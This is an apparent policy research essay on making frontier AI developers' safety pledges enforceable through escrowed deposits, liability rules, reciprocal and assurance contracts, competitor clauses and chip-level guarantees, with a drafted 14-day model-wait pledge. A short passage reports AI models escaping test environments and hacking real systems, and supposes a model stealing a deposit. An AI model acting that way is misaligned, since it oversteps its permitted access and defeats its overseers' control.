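Besides penalizing a broken promise, the law can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but the developer can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause treats the harm as if it were only as large as its assets, so it spends too little on preventing it. The company also has less reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to the victims.

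Suppose a developer's model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a $3 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $5 billion of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But if the developer must pay for any harm it causes and has only $131 billion to pay with, the safeguard reduces its expected payments by just $655 million. The developer would need at least $600 billion in assets for the safeguard to be in its interest.

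A negligence rule does better because the developer pays only if it took too little care. Buying the safeguard would then free the developer from all liability, not just half of it, and assets of $300 billion would be enough, though our developer has less than that. Victims might also collect less than the developer's cash on hand, because suppliers could have large claims too. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. A company is worth more than its cash, but a catastrophe would probably destroy much of its other value.

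A good argument for penalising the breach of a pledge, instead of waiting for the harm, is that the fine can be much smaller. A fine for releasing a model without its safeguards has to exceed the developer's gain from doing so, which may be $2 billion, but it doesn't have to exceed the damage, which may be $1 trillion. A rich developer can pay a fine based on the gain, but one that is nearly bankrupt may be unable to pay even that, as Wyoming found with its coal companies. Legislators can require financially weak developers to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets.

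### Do enforceable pledges become vaguer?

The most common worry about making pledges enforceable is that companies will promise less. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, and the attorney general can fine it for breaking that framework. From its lawyers' point of view, the safest framework commits the developer to very little. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose and requires only that they explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

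There is some evidence that developers respond this way. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. This let it keep making promises in the policy without necessarily making them enforceable under SB 53. The law probably didn't cause Anthropic to withdraw its pledge to pause, although the withdrawal came less than two months after the law took effect. Staff had seen early discussion of the change about eight months before California enacted SB 53.

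Mowshowitz thinks that in its S-1, Anthropic plays down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could a wish to appeal to investors.

The usual reply is that the law can set minimum contents for a framework. All three state laws list ten topics that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the security of its weights. New York goes a little further than California by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and by letting a new state office add reporting requirements. In the EU, a developer with a vague framework still has the same duty to assess and reduce risks.

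It is too early to know how well this works for AI, since New York's law hasn't taken effect and the framework duty in Illinois is more than a year away. Privacy policies offer a rough comparison, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has prescribed much of their content since 2018. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of 6,278 policies from before and after the change. The later versions covered more of the required topics and were more specific on average. But many still missed key requirements, and some covered more topics only by becoming less specific about them.

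Requiring minimum contents therefore seems better at preventing omissions than at preventing vagueness. Legislators could reduce the vagueness by requiring each framework to name its tests, passing scores and deadlines. But the developer would still choose the scores, and could choose ones its models were sure to pass.

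## What a safety pledge backed by a deposit would look like

No frontier developer appears to have put up money that it would lose by breaking a safety pledge. The nearest proposals concern insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a catastrophe bond that a developer would issue through a separate legal entity. That entity would hold investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay the investors a regular fee, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the collateral would fund payouts and the investors would bear the loss.

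A catastrophe bond pays out after a disaster, whether or not the developer kept its promises, and the money at risk belongs to investors. The bond would affect the developer mainly through the fee it pays, which should be higher if investors think it careless. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that full collateral makes this cover expensive, and that catastrophe bonds can't replace standard setting, underwriting and auditing.

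Some theoretical work supports attaching a penalty to the promise itself. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled a race between AI developers. Voluntary commitments led to socially good outcomes in every short race they considered, provided that peers or an institution punished developers for breaking them. Punishing all risk-taking, whether or not the developer had promised anything, could make outcomes worse. Because these results come from a mathematical model, they are only weak evidence of how real companies would respond.

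Anyone designing a deposit-backed pledge today has to combine parts that exist separately, such as escrow accounts, the staged refunds of mine reclamation bonds, and the evaluators who already work inside some companies.

### Five pledges, graded

A pledge is suited to a deposit if an adjudicator can tell a breach from compliance, which makes the gap between p and q wide. The developer's gain from breaking the pledge must also be small enough for a deposit to cover.

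| Pledge | Can an adjudicator tell? | Gain from breaking it | Fit with a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report by a date | Yes, from the company's website | Small | Very good, though the report may be empty |
| Admit named evaluators | Mostly, because the evaluators know | Moderate | Good |
| Wait a stated time before using a new model for further development | Partly, from internal logs | Moderate, but growing | Fair |
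| Spend a stated share of compute on safety | Only with an auditor and detailed counting rules | Large | Poor |
| Pause at a dangerous capability | Rarely | Possibly enormous | Very poor |

A pledge to publish risk reports would be easy to back with a deposit. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed requiring large developers to publish one at least every six months. Finishing a report on time costs little, so a deposit of a few million dollars would probably be enough to get developers to do it, but it wouldn't improve safety much.

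Access for evaluators is more useful and still fairly easy to check. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. An evaluator can report being turned away, so the evidence doesn't depend on the company alone. The condition would have to define access. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists details that a developer could report about each training run, including which outside bodies it has contracted to test the model, what resources they have and how many weeks they will get. A pledge could fix those figures in advance. Evaluators who hope for another contract may be reluctant to complain, so they could sign a short monthly statement that they had the promised access. A missing statement would count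 as a breach unless the developer could explain it.

A compute pledge has a number in it, but OpenAI's promise of 20 percent showed how many meanings one number can have.

A deposit is least suited to the most important pledge, which is to pause when a model reaches a dangerous capability. METR found conditions for pausing in many published frameworks, but a developer can dispute whether a condition applies even when it contains a precise score. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a framework in which xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A pause also has no set length, so a developer could gain more from breaking the pledge than it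 is able to deposit.

### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pledge that falls in the middle of the table. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called the wait experimental, and its aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that he recommends 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

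Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work.

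The delay is a real sacrifice, since Amodei says US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a deposit would be hard to attach to it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied. An adjudicator could at most check that pretraining didn't begin before an agreed date. Press reports also differ on what is being delayed, because Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release.

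The waiting period is a better candidate, because it has a fixed length and recurs with each new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". A deposit would be one way to formalize them.

### What the wait is worth

The size of the deposit depends on what Anthropic would gain by using a new model early. A developer that waits 14 days doesn't lose 14 days, because its researchers carry on with the previous model. It loses only the extra speed. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast. The work that the developer does during a wait of w days would then have taken w/s days with the new model, so the wait sets it back by

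w(1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait costs about 2.3 days of progress.

The dollar value of a day is harder to estimate. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that developers recoup much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competition squeezes their margins, so every week of delay costs them money (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose a day's progress is worth $100 million, and a developer has a 60 percent chance of forfeiting the deposit if it breaks the pledge and a 2 percent chance if it complies. The 60 percent figure is lower than the 90 percent used earlier because most of the evidence is inside the company. The deposit inequality then gives these amounts.

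| Wait | Speed-up from the new model | Progress lost | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 20 percent | 2.3 days | $0.40 billion |
| 14 days | 100 percent | 7 days | $1.21 billion |
| 90 days | 20 percent | 15 days | $2.59 billion |
| 90 days | 100 percent | 45 days | $7.76 billion |

All the inputs are guesses, and the value of a day is the least certain. But the largest developers could probably afford the deposits. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so the largest deposit in the table is less than a tenth of that.

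### A draft of the pledge

The draft below assumes a 14-day wait, a 20 percent speed-up and a deposit of $500 million, which leaves some margin above the $402 million minimum. It is an illustration, and Anthropic has proposed nothing like it.

| Term | Draft | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new model outscores every model that has already completed a wait, on tests that a named evaluator runs | The scores, but only for models that the developer discloses |
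| Wait | 14 days from the day the developer files a hash of the model's final weights. Until the wait ends, only listed accounts may run the model, for safety testing and security work | The filing date, but not who ran the model |
| Evidence | Access logs and computing records, open to two named evaluators, who sign a statement after each wait | That the evaluators signed, but not that the logs are complete |
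| Adjudicator | A panel of three. The developer and the promisee each choose one member, and those two choose the third | Who the members are and what they decide |
| Forfeiture | $1 million for a brief, isolated use that the developer reports within 48 hours. Otherwise $100 million for the first day and about $31 million for each further day. The full $500 million for hiding or destroying logs | The amount, once the panel has ruled |
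| Return date | Six months after the last wait under the pledge ends | Everything |
| Amendment | The developer can lengthen the wait alone but needs the promisee's consent to shorten it. The pledge runs for two years | Everything |

**Trigger.** "Advances the frontier" might mean that a model is the best in the world or only Anthropic's best. Under the first reading, a developer slightly behind its rivals would never have to wait. The draft therefore compares each model with the developer's own earlier ones. It counts only those that have completed a wait, because otherwise a developer could make twenty small updates in a row and claim that none was much of an advance. The draft doesn't exempt special-purpose models, which should prevent a dispute like the one over xAI's coding model.

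The 14-day wait starts when the developer files a hash of the model's weights, which it can do only once the weights are fixed. Starting the wait "after training" would be unclear, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run. A developer could declare the training finished and go on improving the model during the 14 days, or it could put a half-trained version to work. The developer has a good reason to file the hash promptly, because it can't use the model for research until 14 days after filing. If it trains the model further and the result scores higher, it must file a new hash and wait another 14 days.

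Anthropic's announcement restricts research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so whether a use is a breach depends on its purpose. An engineer who asks the new model to repair a data-processing script might be helping the security team or preparing the next training run. A list of permitted accounts mostly avoids this problem, since any use outside the list, including generating training data, is a breach. The draft would also have to forbid public release during the wait, or Anthropic's researchers could use the model as customers. If the model were otherwise ready to sell, the lost sales would add to the gain from breaking the pledge, so the deposit would have to be larger.

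**Evidence.** *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* lists, among other details, the location of a developer's computing clusters and their total computing power. With this information, evaluators could compare the clusters' capacity with the usage recorded in the logs. A large team of AI agents running for a week would probably leave a visible gap. Ten researchers using the model by hand would not, so evaluators would have to rely on the logs and on staff willing to talk.

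A missing log can hide a breach, so a developer must forfeit as much for withholding one as for the worst breach it might conceal. If evaluators lost all access to the logs, and the chance of forfeiture after a breach fell from 60 to 20 percent, the smallest sufficient deposit would rise from about $400 million to $1.3 billion.

**Adjudicator.** The evaluators establish what happened, but a separate panel rules on it because the evaluators' continued access depends on the company. The panel's fee should be the same whichever way it decides. The escrow agent holding the deposit must also be independent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an insurer owned by the company it covers would probably agree if its parent wanted to take on more risk, and an escrow agent owned by the developer would have the same weakness. A public body might eventually be a better adjudicator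 than the panel. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence the power to decide when a pause in training is warranted, and a body with that power could also rule on a 14-day wait.

Anthropic's announcement names no promisee (a party to whom the pledge is made), so nobody can refuse a change. A pledge backed by a deposit needs a promisee, perhaps a government agency or a foundation set up for the purpose. The promisee should receive none of the forfeited money, which could be split between whoever proves the breach and an unconnected charity.

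**Forfeiture.** Each extra day of early use would be worth about $17 million to the developer. At the assumed probabilities, a forfeit of $29 million a day is enough to deter it, and the draft sets the forfeit at $31 million. The forfeit for the first day is higher because a short breach is easier to miss. The $1 million tier is for accidents, such as an employee opening the wrong model. Without it, a careful company would risk losing a large sum over an accident, and its staff would have a strong reason not to report it.

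**Return and amendment.** The temptation to break the pledge ends on day 15, so the six months are only for discovering breaches. In practice, a developer that trains several frontier models a year would leave the money in place for the whole two years. The one-way amendment rule fits Amodei's statement that he expects the wait to grow longer if it changes at all. To avoid a sudden lapse, the developer should also have to announce whether it will renew six months before the pledge ends. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests early renewal for commitments built into chips, because a party's failure to renew then gives the others some warning.

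If a developer trained four such models a year, waiting would cost it about $930 million. For a company that really means to wait, making the promise believable with a deposit would add at most $90 million, or about a tenth as much. Tying up the money at 10 percent a year would account for $50 million of that, and the risk of wrongful forfeiture for up to $40 million.

### How far the problems of states apply to companies

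Patell and Guest see three difficulties with using escrow to reassure other countries about powerful American AI.

The first difficulty is deciding when to return the asset. If the United States got it back on a fixed date, or when AI development reached some stage, it could behave well until then and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest waiting until well after the AI reaches that stage, so that adversaries have time to negotiate or catch up. Another option is to use an asset that can stay in escrow forever. The difficulty nearly disappears for the waiting period, because after 14 days the developer is free to do what it was tempted to do. It is as serious for a pledge to pause at a dangerous capability as it is for states, because the temptation lasts as long as the danger.

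The amount of the deposit is also hard to set. A sum large enough to restrain a state that could dominate the world may be politically impossible, while a smaller one may not deter it. Companies are easier to deal with, because most of what they gain from breaking a pledge is money, and a board can approve a deposit of $500 million. But even a company's deposit may be too small in the case the waiting period is meant to guard against, when a new model could start runaway self-improvement. The first developer to use such a model might expect to gain more than the company is worth today, and no developer can deposit more than it has. So a deposit would enforce the wait fairly well while each new model speeds up research by 20 percent, but might fail if one sped it up a hundredfold.

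Finally, a state with powerful AI might take the asset back by force. Patell and Guest give a partial answer. The holder could destroy the asset as soon as it noticed an attack on an adversary, so an aggressor would have to attack the holder and the adversary at the same time. A company couldn't take its deposit back from a bank by force. It is much more likely to sue the escrow agent, lobby for a law that releases the money, or enter bankruptcy and leave its creditors to claim the deposit. An AI model might also steal the deposit. Johnson notes that in the summer of 2026, models from several leading developers escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems. A deposit in a smart contract might be a more attractive target for such a model than one at a bank, which can often freeze or reverse a suspicious transfer.

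These difficulties arise from power shift, in which the stakes outgrow the deposit, and type shift, in which the promisor's aims change. Power shift also weakens the evidence about a promisor, because a country's behavior while others can constrain it may reveal little about how it would behave once they can't.

Power shift applies to companies in a milder form. Anthropic's conduct when rivals are weeks behind may not predict its conduct with a two-year lead. Its finances are also changing quickly. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A company could make its deposit grow by setting it as a share of revenue. If $500 million were 1 percent of a developer's yearly revenue and that revenue quadrupled, the developer would have to raise the deposit to $2 billion.

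On type shift, Patell and Guest add that adversaries may expect the worst, because no official has ever held the kind of power that such AI would give. Companies change too, and Anthropic gained many new shareholders when it went public. A deposit still works under most new managers or owners, as long as the agreement also binds anyone who buys the company or its models.

A deposit can't restrain leaders who come to think something matters more than money. One example could be the belief, found in Amodei's essay, that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A chief executive who thought a two-week wait would let that happen might forfeit $500 million and believe it was right.

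### Stakes other than cash

A developer could also put up its own shares, computing hardware or some of its power to make decisions.

| Stake | Cost while nothing goes wrong | If AI becomes far more valuable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The developer can't invest it | It deters less | Fixed sums become trivial |
| Equity | Low | It roughly keeps pace | It is worth least when the company is failing |
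| Remotely usable chips | Low, because the developer keeps using them | It keeps pace until the chips age | The host gains a hold over the developer |
| Control rights | Almost none | It becomes more valuable | Nobody knows what it is worth |

Equity is the most natural answer to power shift. Shares worth $402 million are about 0.04 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion. If the company's value and its gain from breaking the pledge both grew tenfold, the same shares would still cover the gain. But their value can move a lot in the short run. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, and they fell below that price within days. They then rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Five million shares would have been worth $415 million at the offering price and $532 million at that close.

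If the company issues new shares for the deposit, forfeiting them dilutes every shareholder slightly, and the people who decided to break the pledge may barely notice. Using shares that belong to the chief executive and other senior managers would put the loss on the people who make the decision, though they are wealthy enough not to be troubled by a large loss. Either way, a developer close to collapse has little to lose, as with the coal companies' self-bonds.

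**Chips** are Patell and Guest's preferred asset for indefinite escrow. The United States would house a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A developer could similarly keep chips in a data centre run by an independent operator, who would be instructed to cut off the developer's access after a ruling against it. The developer could otherwise keep using the chips, which would avoid most of the $50 million a year that a cash deposit costs. Losing the chips could also hurt the developer more than losing their value in cash, because replacements may take months to arrive. But the chips would need replacing every few years, and the operator might threaten to cut the developer off for reasons of its own, or try to copy the models running on them.

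Hardware might also enforce the wait directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes devices that would let a user commit irrevocably to a set of rules for a fixed time and could prove to others that the commitment existed. No deposit would be at stake, because the developer couldn't break the rule. It would still be hard to write a rule that allowed safety tests on a new model but blocked capability research. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may need several years of development.

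**Control rights** would take effect only after a breach. For example, an outside trustee might gain a veto over the developer's next training run for a year. Companies already divide control in somewhat similar ways. A committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust appoints some of the company's directors. A veto becomes more valuable as models become more powerful, and a rich developer can't absorb losing control the way it can absorb losing cash. However, a wrongful forfeiture would be very hard to undo, because the developer couldn't recover the lost year. The trustee might also enjoy the power and so have a reason to hope for a breach. Control rights therefore seem best kept for deliberate breaches, with cash covering the smaller ones.

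### Objections to deposits

Deposits may favour rich companies. For a developer that has just raised $81 billion, $500 million is a small sum, but most start-ups could not raise it. Deposits might therefore shut out new competitors if governments or large customers came to expect them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar point about insurance, predicting that the largest AI firms would insure themselves if the law let them.

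The deposit should be proportional to the gain from breaking the pledge, which is usually smaller for small companies. If a day's progress were worth $1 million to a developer instead of $100 million, the developer would need to deposit only about $4 million. A government could also exempt small developers. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Large companies would still have some advantage, because they can generally raise money more cheaply.

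Developers could instead pool their money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers a not-for-profit insurer that frontier companies would own together. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make them jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for, which would give them a financial reason to watch each other. A shared deposit would do the same. But if five companies contributed equally, one that broke its pledge would lose only a fifth of the forfeited money, so the pool would have to stake about $2 billion to deter it. Taking the offender's own money first, and using the pool only for what it couldn't pay, would be cheaper.

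Another objection is that a deposit locks in rules that may turn out to be mistaken. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises a more extreme version of this concern, that AI systems able to bind themselves might leave no recourse when the stakes are high. The 14-day wait could easily prove to be a mistake. If a developer's new model were much better aligned than its old one, the rule would keep the old model doing the company's research for another two weeks.

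Keeping the pledge short and letting the promisee agree to changes would partly answer this objection. The panel could also be allowed to approve early use within 48 hours for a stated reason, such as a cyberattack that the old model can't stop. If all of that fails, the developer can still break the rule and lose the deposit.

Some people worry that companies will break the pledge and write the deposit off as a business expense. The day-care study supports this worry, since the parents in Haifa seem to have treated a small fine as a price. Being able to deduct the forfeit from tax would make little difference, because a developer would normally also pay tax on what it gained from the breach, and the two roughly cancel out if the tax rate is the same.

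A large enough deposit makes writing it off a bad deal, but nobody can be sure how large is enough, so the agreement shouldn't let a single payment release the developer from its pledge. In the draft, the daily charge continues for as long as the prohibited use does, up to the full deposit. The agreement could also require the developer to refill the account before it runs any new model for research, and require the panel to publish its ruling so that staff, customers and regulators can act on it. A developer might still pay once and refuse to refill the account. The promisee would then have no further leverage over it, but would at least know that the pledge was over.

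## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

The draft pledge binds one developer but not its rivals. If the rivals use the two weeks to catch up, the developer loses its lead, and the delay may not have made anyone safer. For much the same reason, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A developer that won't promise to hold back unconditionally might still promise to do so if its rivals do too.

### A game between two companies

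Suppose a developer and its only serious rival each choose whether to race or to hold back until their safeguards are ready. If both hold back, each earns $6 billion. If both race, each earns $3 billion, because they spend heavily just to stay level. If one races alone, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $1 billion.

The developer earns $2 billion more by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both race and earn $3 billion each, although each would earn $6 billion if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

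The table shows how a deposit changes the developer's earnings, in billions of dollars, if racing carries an expected forfeit of $3 billion.

| The developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| Race, with no deposit | 8 | 3 |
| Race, with an unconditional deposit | 5 | 0 |
| Race, with a deposit it loses only if the rival held back | 5 | 3 |

If an unconditional deposit makes the developer's expected loss from racing more than $2 billion, holding back is its best choice whatever the rival does. But if only the developer posts a deposit, the rival can see that the developer will hold back, so it races. The developer then earns $1 billion instead of the $3 billion it would have earned without the deposit.

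Both developers would be better off if they posted deposits, but neither has a reason to post one. A developer that doesn't post earns $8 billion instead of $6 billion if its rival has posted, and $3 billion instead of $1 billion if its rival hasn't. Choosing whether to post a deposit is therefore the same dilemma as choosing whether to race.

The last row of the table shows a reciprocal deposit, which a developer loses only if it races while its rival holds back. If both developers post one, joint restraint becomes stable, because racing alone now earns $5 billion instead of $6 billion. But joint racing is also stable, because neither developer forfeits its deposit and one that held back alone would earn only $1 billion.

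Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let r be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, and L the expected forfeit. Holding back earns 6r + (1 − r) on average, and racing earns (8 − L)r + 3(1 − r). Holding back is at least as good when

rL ≥ 2.

A larger deposit can make up for some lack of trust. With an expected forfeit of $3 billion, the developer has to be at least 67 percent confident in its rival, but with an expected forfeit of $10 billion, 20 percent is enough.

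Reciprocal deposits are harder to adjudicate because someone has to find out what both companies did. In the waiting-period example, the chance of forfeiture is 60 percent after a breach and 2 percent after compliance, so an unconditional deposit has to exceed about $3.4 billion for a breach to raise the expected loss by $2 billion. If the adjudicator must also establish that the rival held back, and can do so only 60 percent of the time, the deposit has to exceed about $5.7 billion. The agreement could instead presume that the rival held back unless the developer proves otherwise. That would allow a smaller deposit, but if the rival raced in secret, the developer could remain bound by its pledge because it couldn't prove what the rival did.

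### Assurance contracts

The companies could also agree that neither deposit takes effect until both have signed. A developer then can't lose by signing, because it earns $6 billion if its rival signs too and otherwise earns the $3 billion it would have earned anyway. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

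Suppose ten neighbours want a footbridge that costs $1,000 and is worth $150 to each of them. An organiser asks each to pledge $100 and promises to return the money if anyone refuses. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed such contracts in 1989 and showed that, under a demanding test of which outcomes are stable, a group will fund any project worth more to its members than it costs. Under a weaker test, failure is also stable, because someone who expects the others to refuse gains nothing by pledging. In laboratory experiments that Bagnoli and Michael McKee published in 1991, groups usually reached the target.

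In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract as a way to remove the bad outcome. The organiser also promises a small bonus, say $5, to everyone who pledged if the project fails. A neighbour who pledges now gains $50 if all the others do and $5 if they don't, so pledging is best either way. If everyone sees this, the bridge gets built and the organiser never pays the bonus. (If the bridge needed only nine of the ten pledges, one neighbour could still refuse to pledge and cross it free.) In experiments published in 2021, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found that refund bonuses could raise the campaign success rate by 50 percent or more. Offering the bonus only to early contributors worked about as well and cost less.

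A government could offer each developer $50 million if it signs and its rival refuses. In the two-company game, signing would then be better than refusing, whatever the rival did. But this approach is harder to use with competitors than with donors.

A developer that stays out of the contract can take customers from those that signed, whereas a neighbour who refuses to pay for the bridge doesn't make the others' contributions worth less. The contract therefore has to cover every company able to race, which means any one of them can block it. A company that expects to win the race may well block it. If the leader would earn $7 billion from a race and $6 billion from joint restraint, a bonus paid when the agreement fails gives it no reason to sign. Someone would have to pay it more than $1 billion when the agreement succeeds.

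Donors have also done their part once they hand over the money, but developers have to keep holding back for months, so besides signatures they need deposits and someone to check on them. A successful contract between donors doesn't usually hurt anyone else either, whereas competitors that agree to slow down may earn their $6 billion partly by selling customers older products at higher prices.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

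Anthropic's policy already contains promises that depend on what its rivals do, but no deposit backs them. The promises appear in an appendix to version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026.

| Clause | Trigger | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
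| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

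In terms of the game, Anthropic promises to delay if no rival is close enough to race against it, or if all its close rivals are also careful. The clauses require no delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic decides for itself whether a trigger applies. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on risk and deployment, and the officer also interprets the policy. No rival has to give them any evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Because the triggers require "clear" or "strong" evidence, uncertainty about rivals generally leaves Anthropic free to continue.

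It isn't clear whether the part of the trigger that concerns Anthropic's own models has been met. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, or for Anthropic to expect that it will. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In a system card, a report published with a new model, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a securities filing the next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, but the filing doesn't specify which future models or when they will arrive, so outsiders can't tell whether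 a highly capable model is "imminent".

METR's evaluators had trouble with the same question. According to Zinner, they read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. They thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. To apply its competitor clauses, Anthropic would have to make similar judgements about OpenAI and Google without access to their internal data.

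Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI applies its safeguards by default but may relax them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must also judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was looser in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

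OpenAI's default seems better, because a lack of evidence about rivals leaves the safeguards in place. The requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless developer's also limits a downward spiral. If both companies had this clause, OpenAI could relax only to a level above its rival's, so the rival could not then cite OpenAI as a reason to relax further. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met, and the clause never requires it to strengthen its safeguards.

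To attach a deposit to a clause like these, the parties would need to replace the company's judgement with an outside finding. Evaluators inside each developer could certify on a fixed date whether that developer had met a named standard, without revealing its secrets to the other developers. The duty to hold back would then continue unless the evaluators certified that a rival had not met the standard.

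Conditional pledges can also weaken one another. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomed Anthropic's honesty about what it could promise, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to loosen their own commitments.

### A model of pledges in a race

Han and colleagues built their model of a technology race around a reciprocal pledge. Two developers compete for a large prize, and each is either safe or unsafe throughout. Safe development costs money, and unsafe development is s times as fast, but an unsafe developer has a probability d of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

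Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times sooner than two safe ones, but lose it with probability d. If the prize is much larger than any other income, both do better by being safe when d is above 1 − 1/s. They may still be unsafe, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize. In the model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, and they settle on safety without help only when d is above 1 − 1/(3s).

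If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the two developers do better by taking the risk. Above 78 percent, they choose safety anyway. Between these limits, they face a dilemma like the one in the two-company game.

Han and colleagues then let developers offer to commit to safety before a race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it loses some of its speed. This penalty comes from either an outside institution or the other developer, which may lose some of its own speed by imposing it. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses to commit.

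In much of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy was to offer a commitment, act safely with anyone who accepted, punish cheats, and race against everyone else. Developers that refused to commit therefore couldn't take advantage of the safe behavior of those that did. When the risk was low, developers that openly declined to commit did best. If punishing a cheat slowed the punisher a lot, some cheats survived.

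The most important assumption is that developers always notice cheating. In the deposit inequality, this makes p 1 and q 0, which is far from true of work inside an AI company. A disaster in the model also hurts only the developer that took the risk, and a 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable in the sense that developers would accept it. If the public bore part of the damage, the range of risks worth taking would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing for the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover.

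The simulations also used 100 developers that meet in pairs and imitate one another, whereas only a few companies develop frontier AI. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results in races with more players, but they leave commitments among more than two companies to future work.

### Binding the chips

A reciprocal deposit still leaves each developer able to race. Two developers might remove that option by using the rule-enforcing devices described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

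1. They agree on a rule, such as no training run above a certain size before 1 June, and load it into the devices on their chips without activating it.
2. Each device issues a signed statement of the rule it holds.
3. The rule takes effect on one company's chips only when its devices have received valid statements covering an agreed number of the other company's chips.
4. It lapses on 1 June unless both companies have renewed it.

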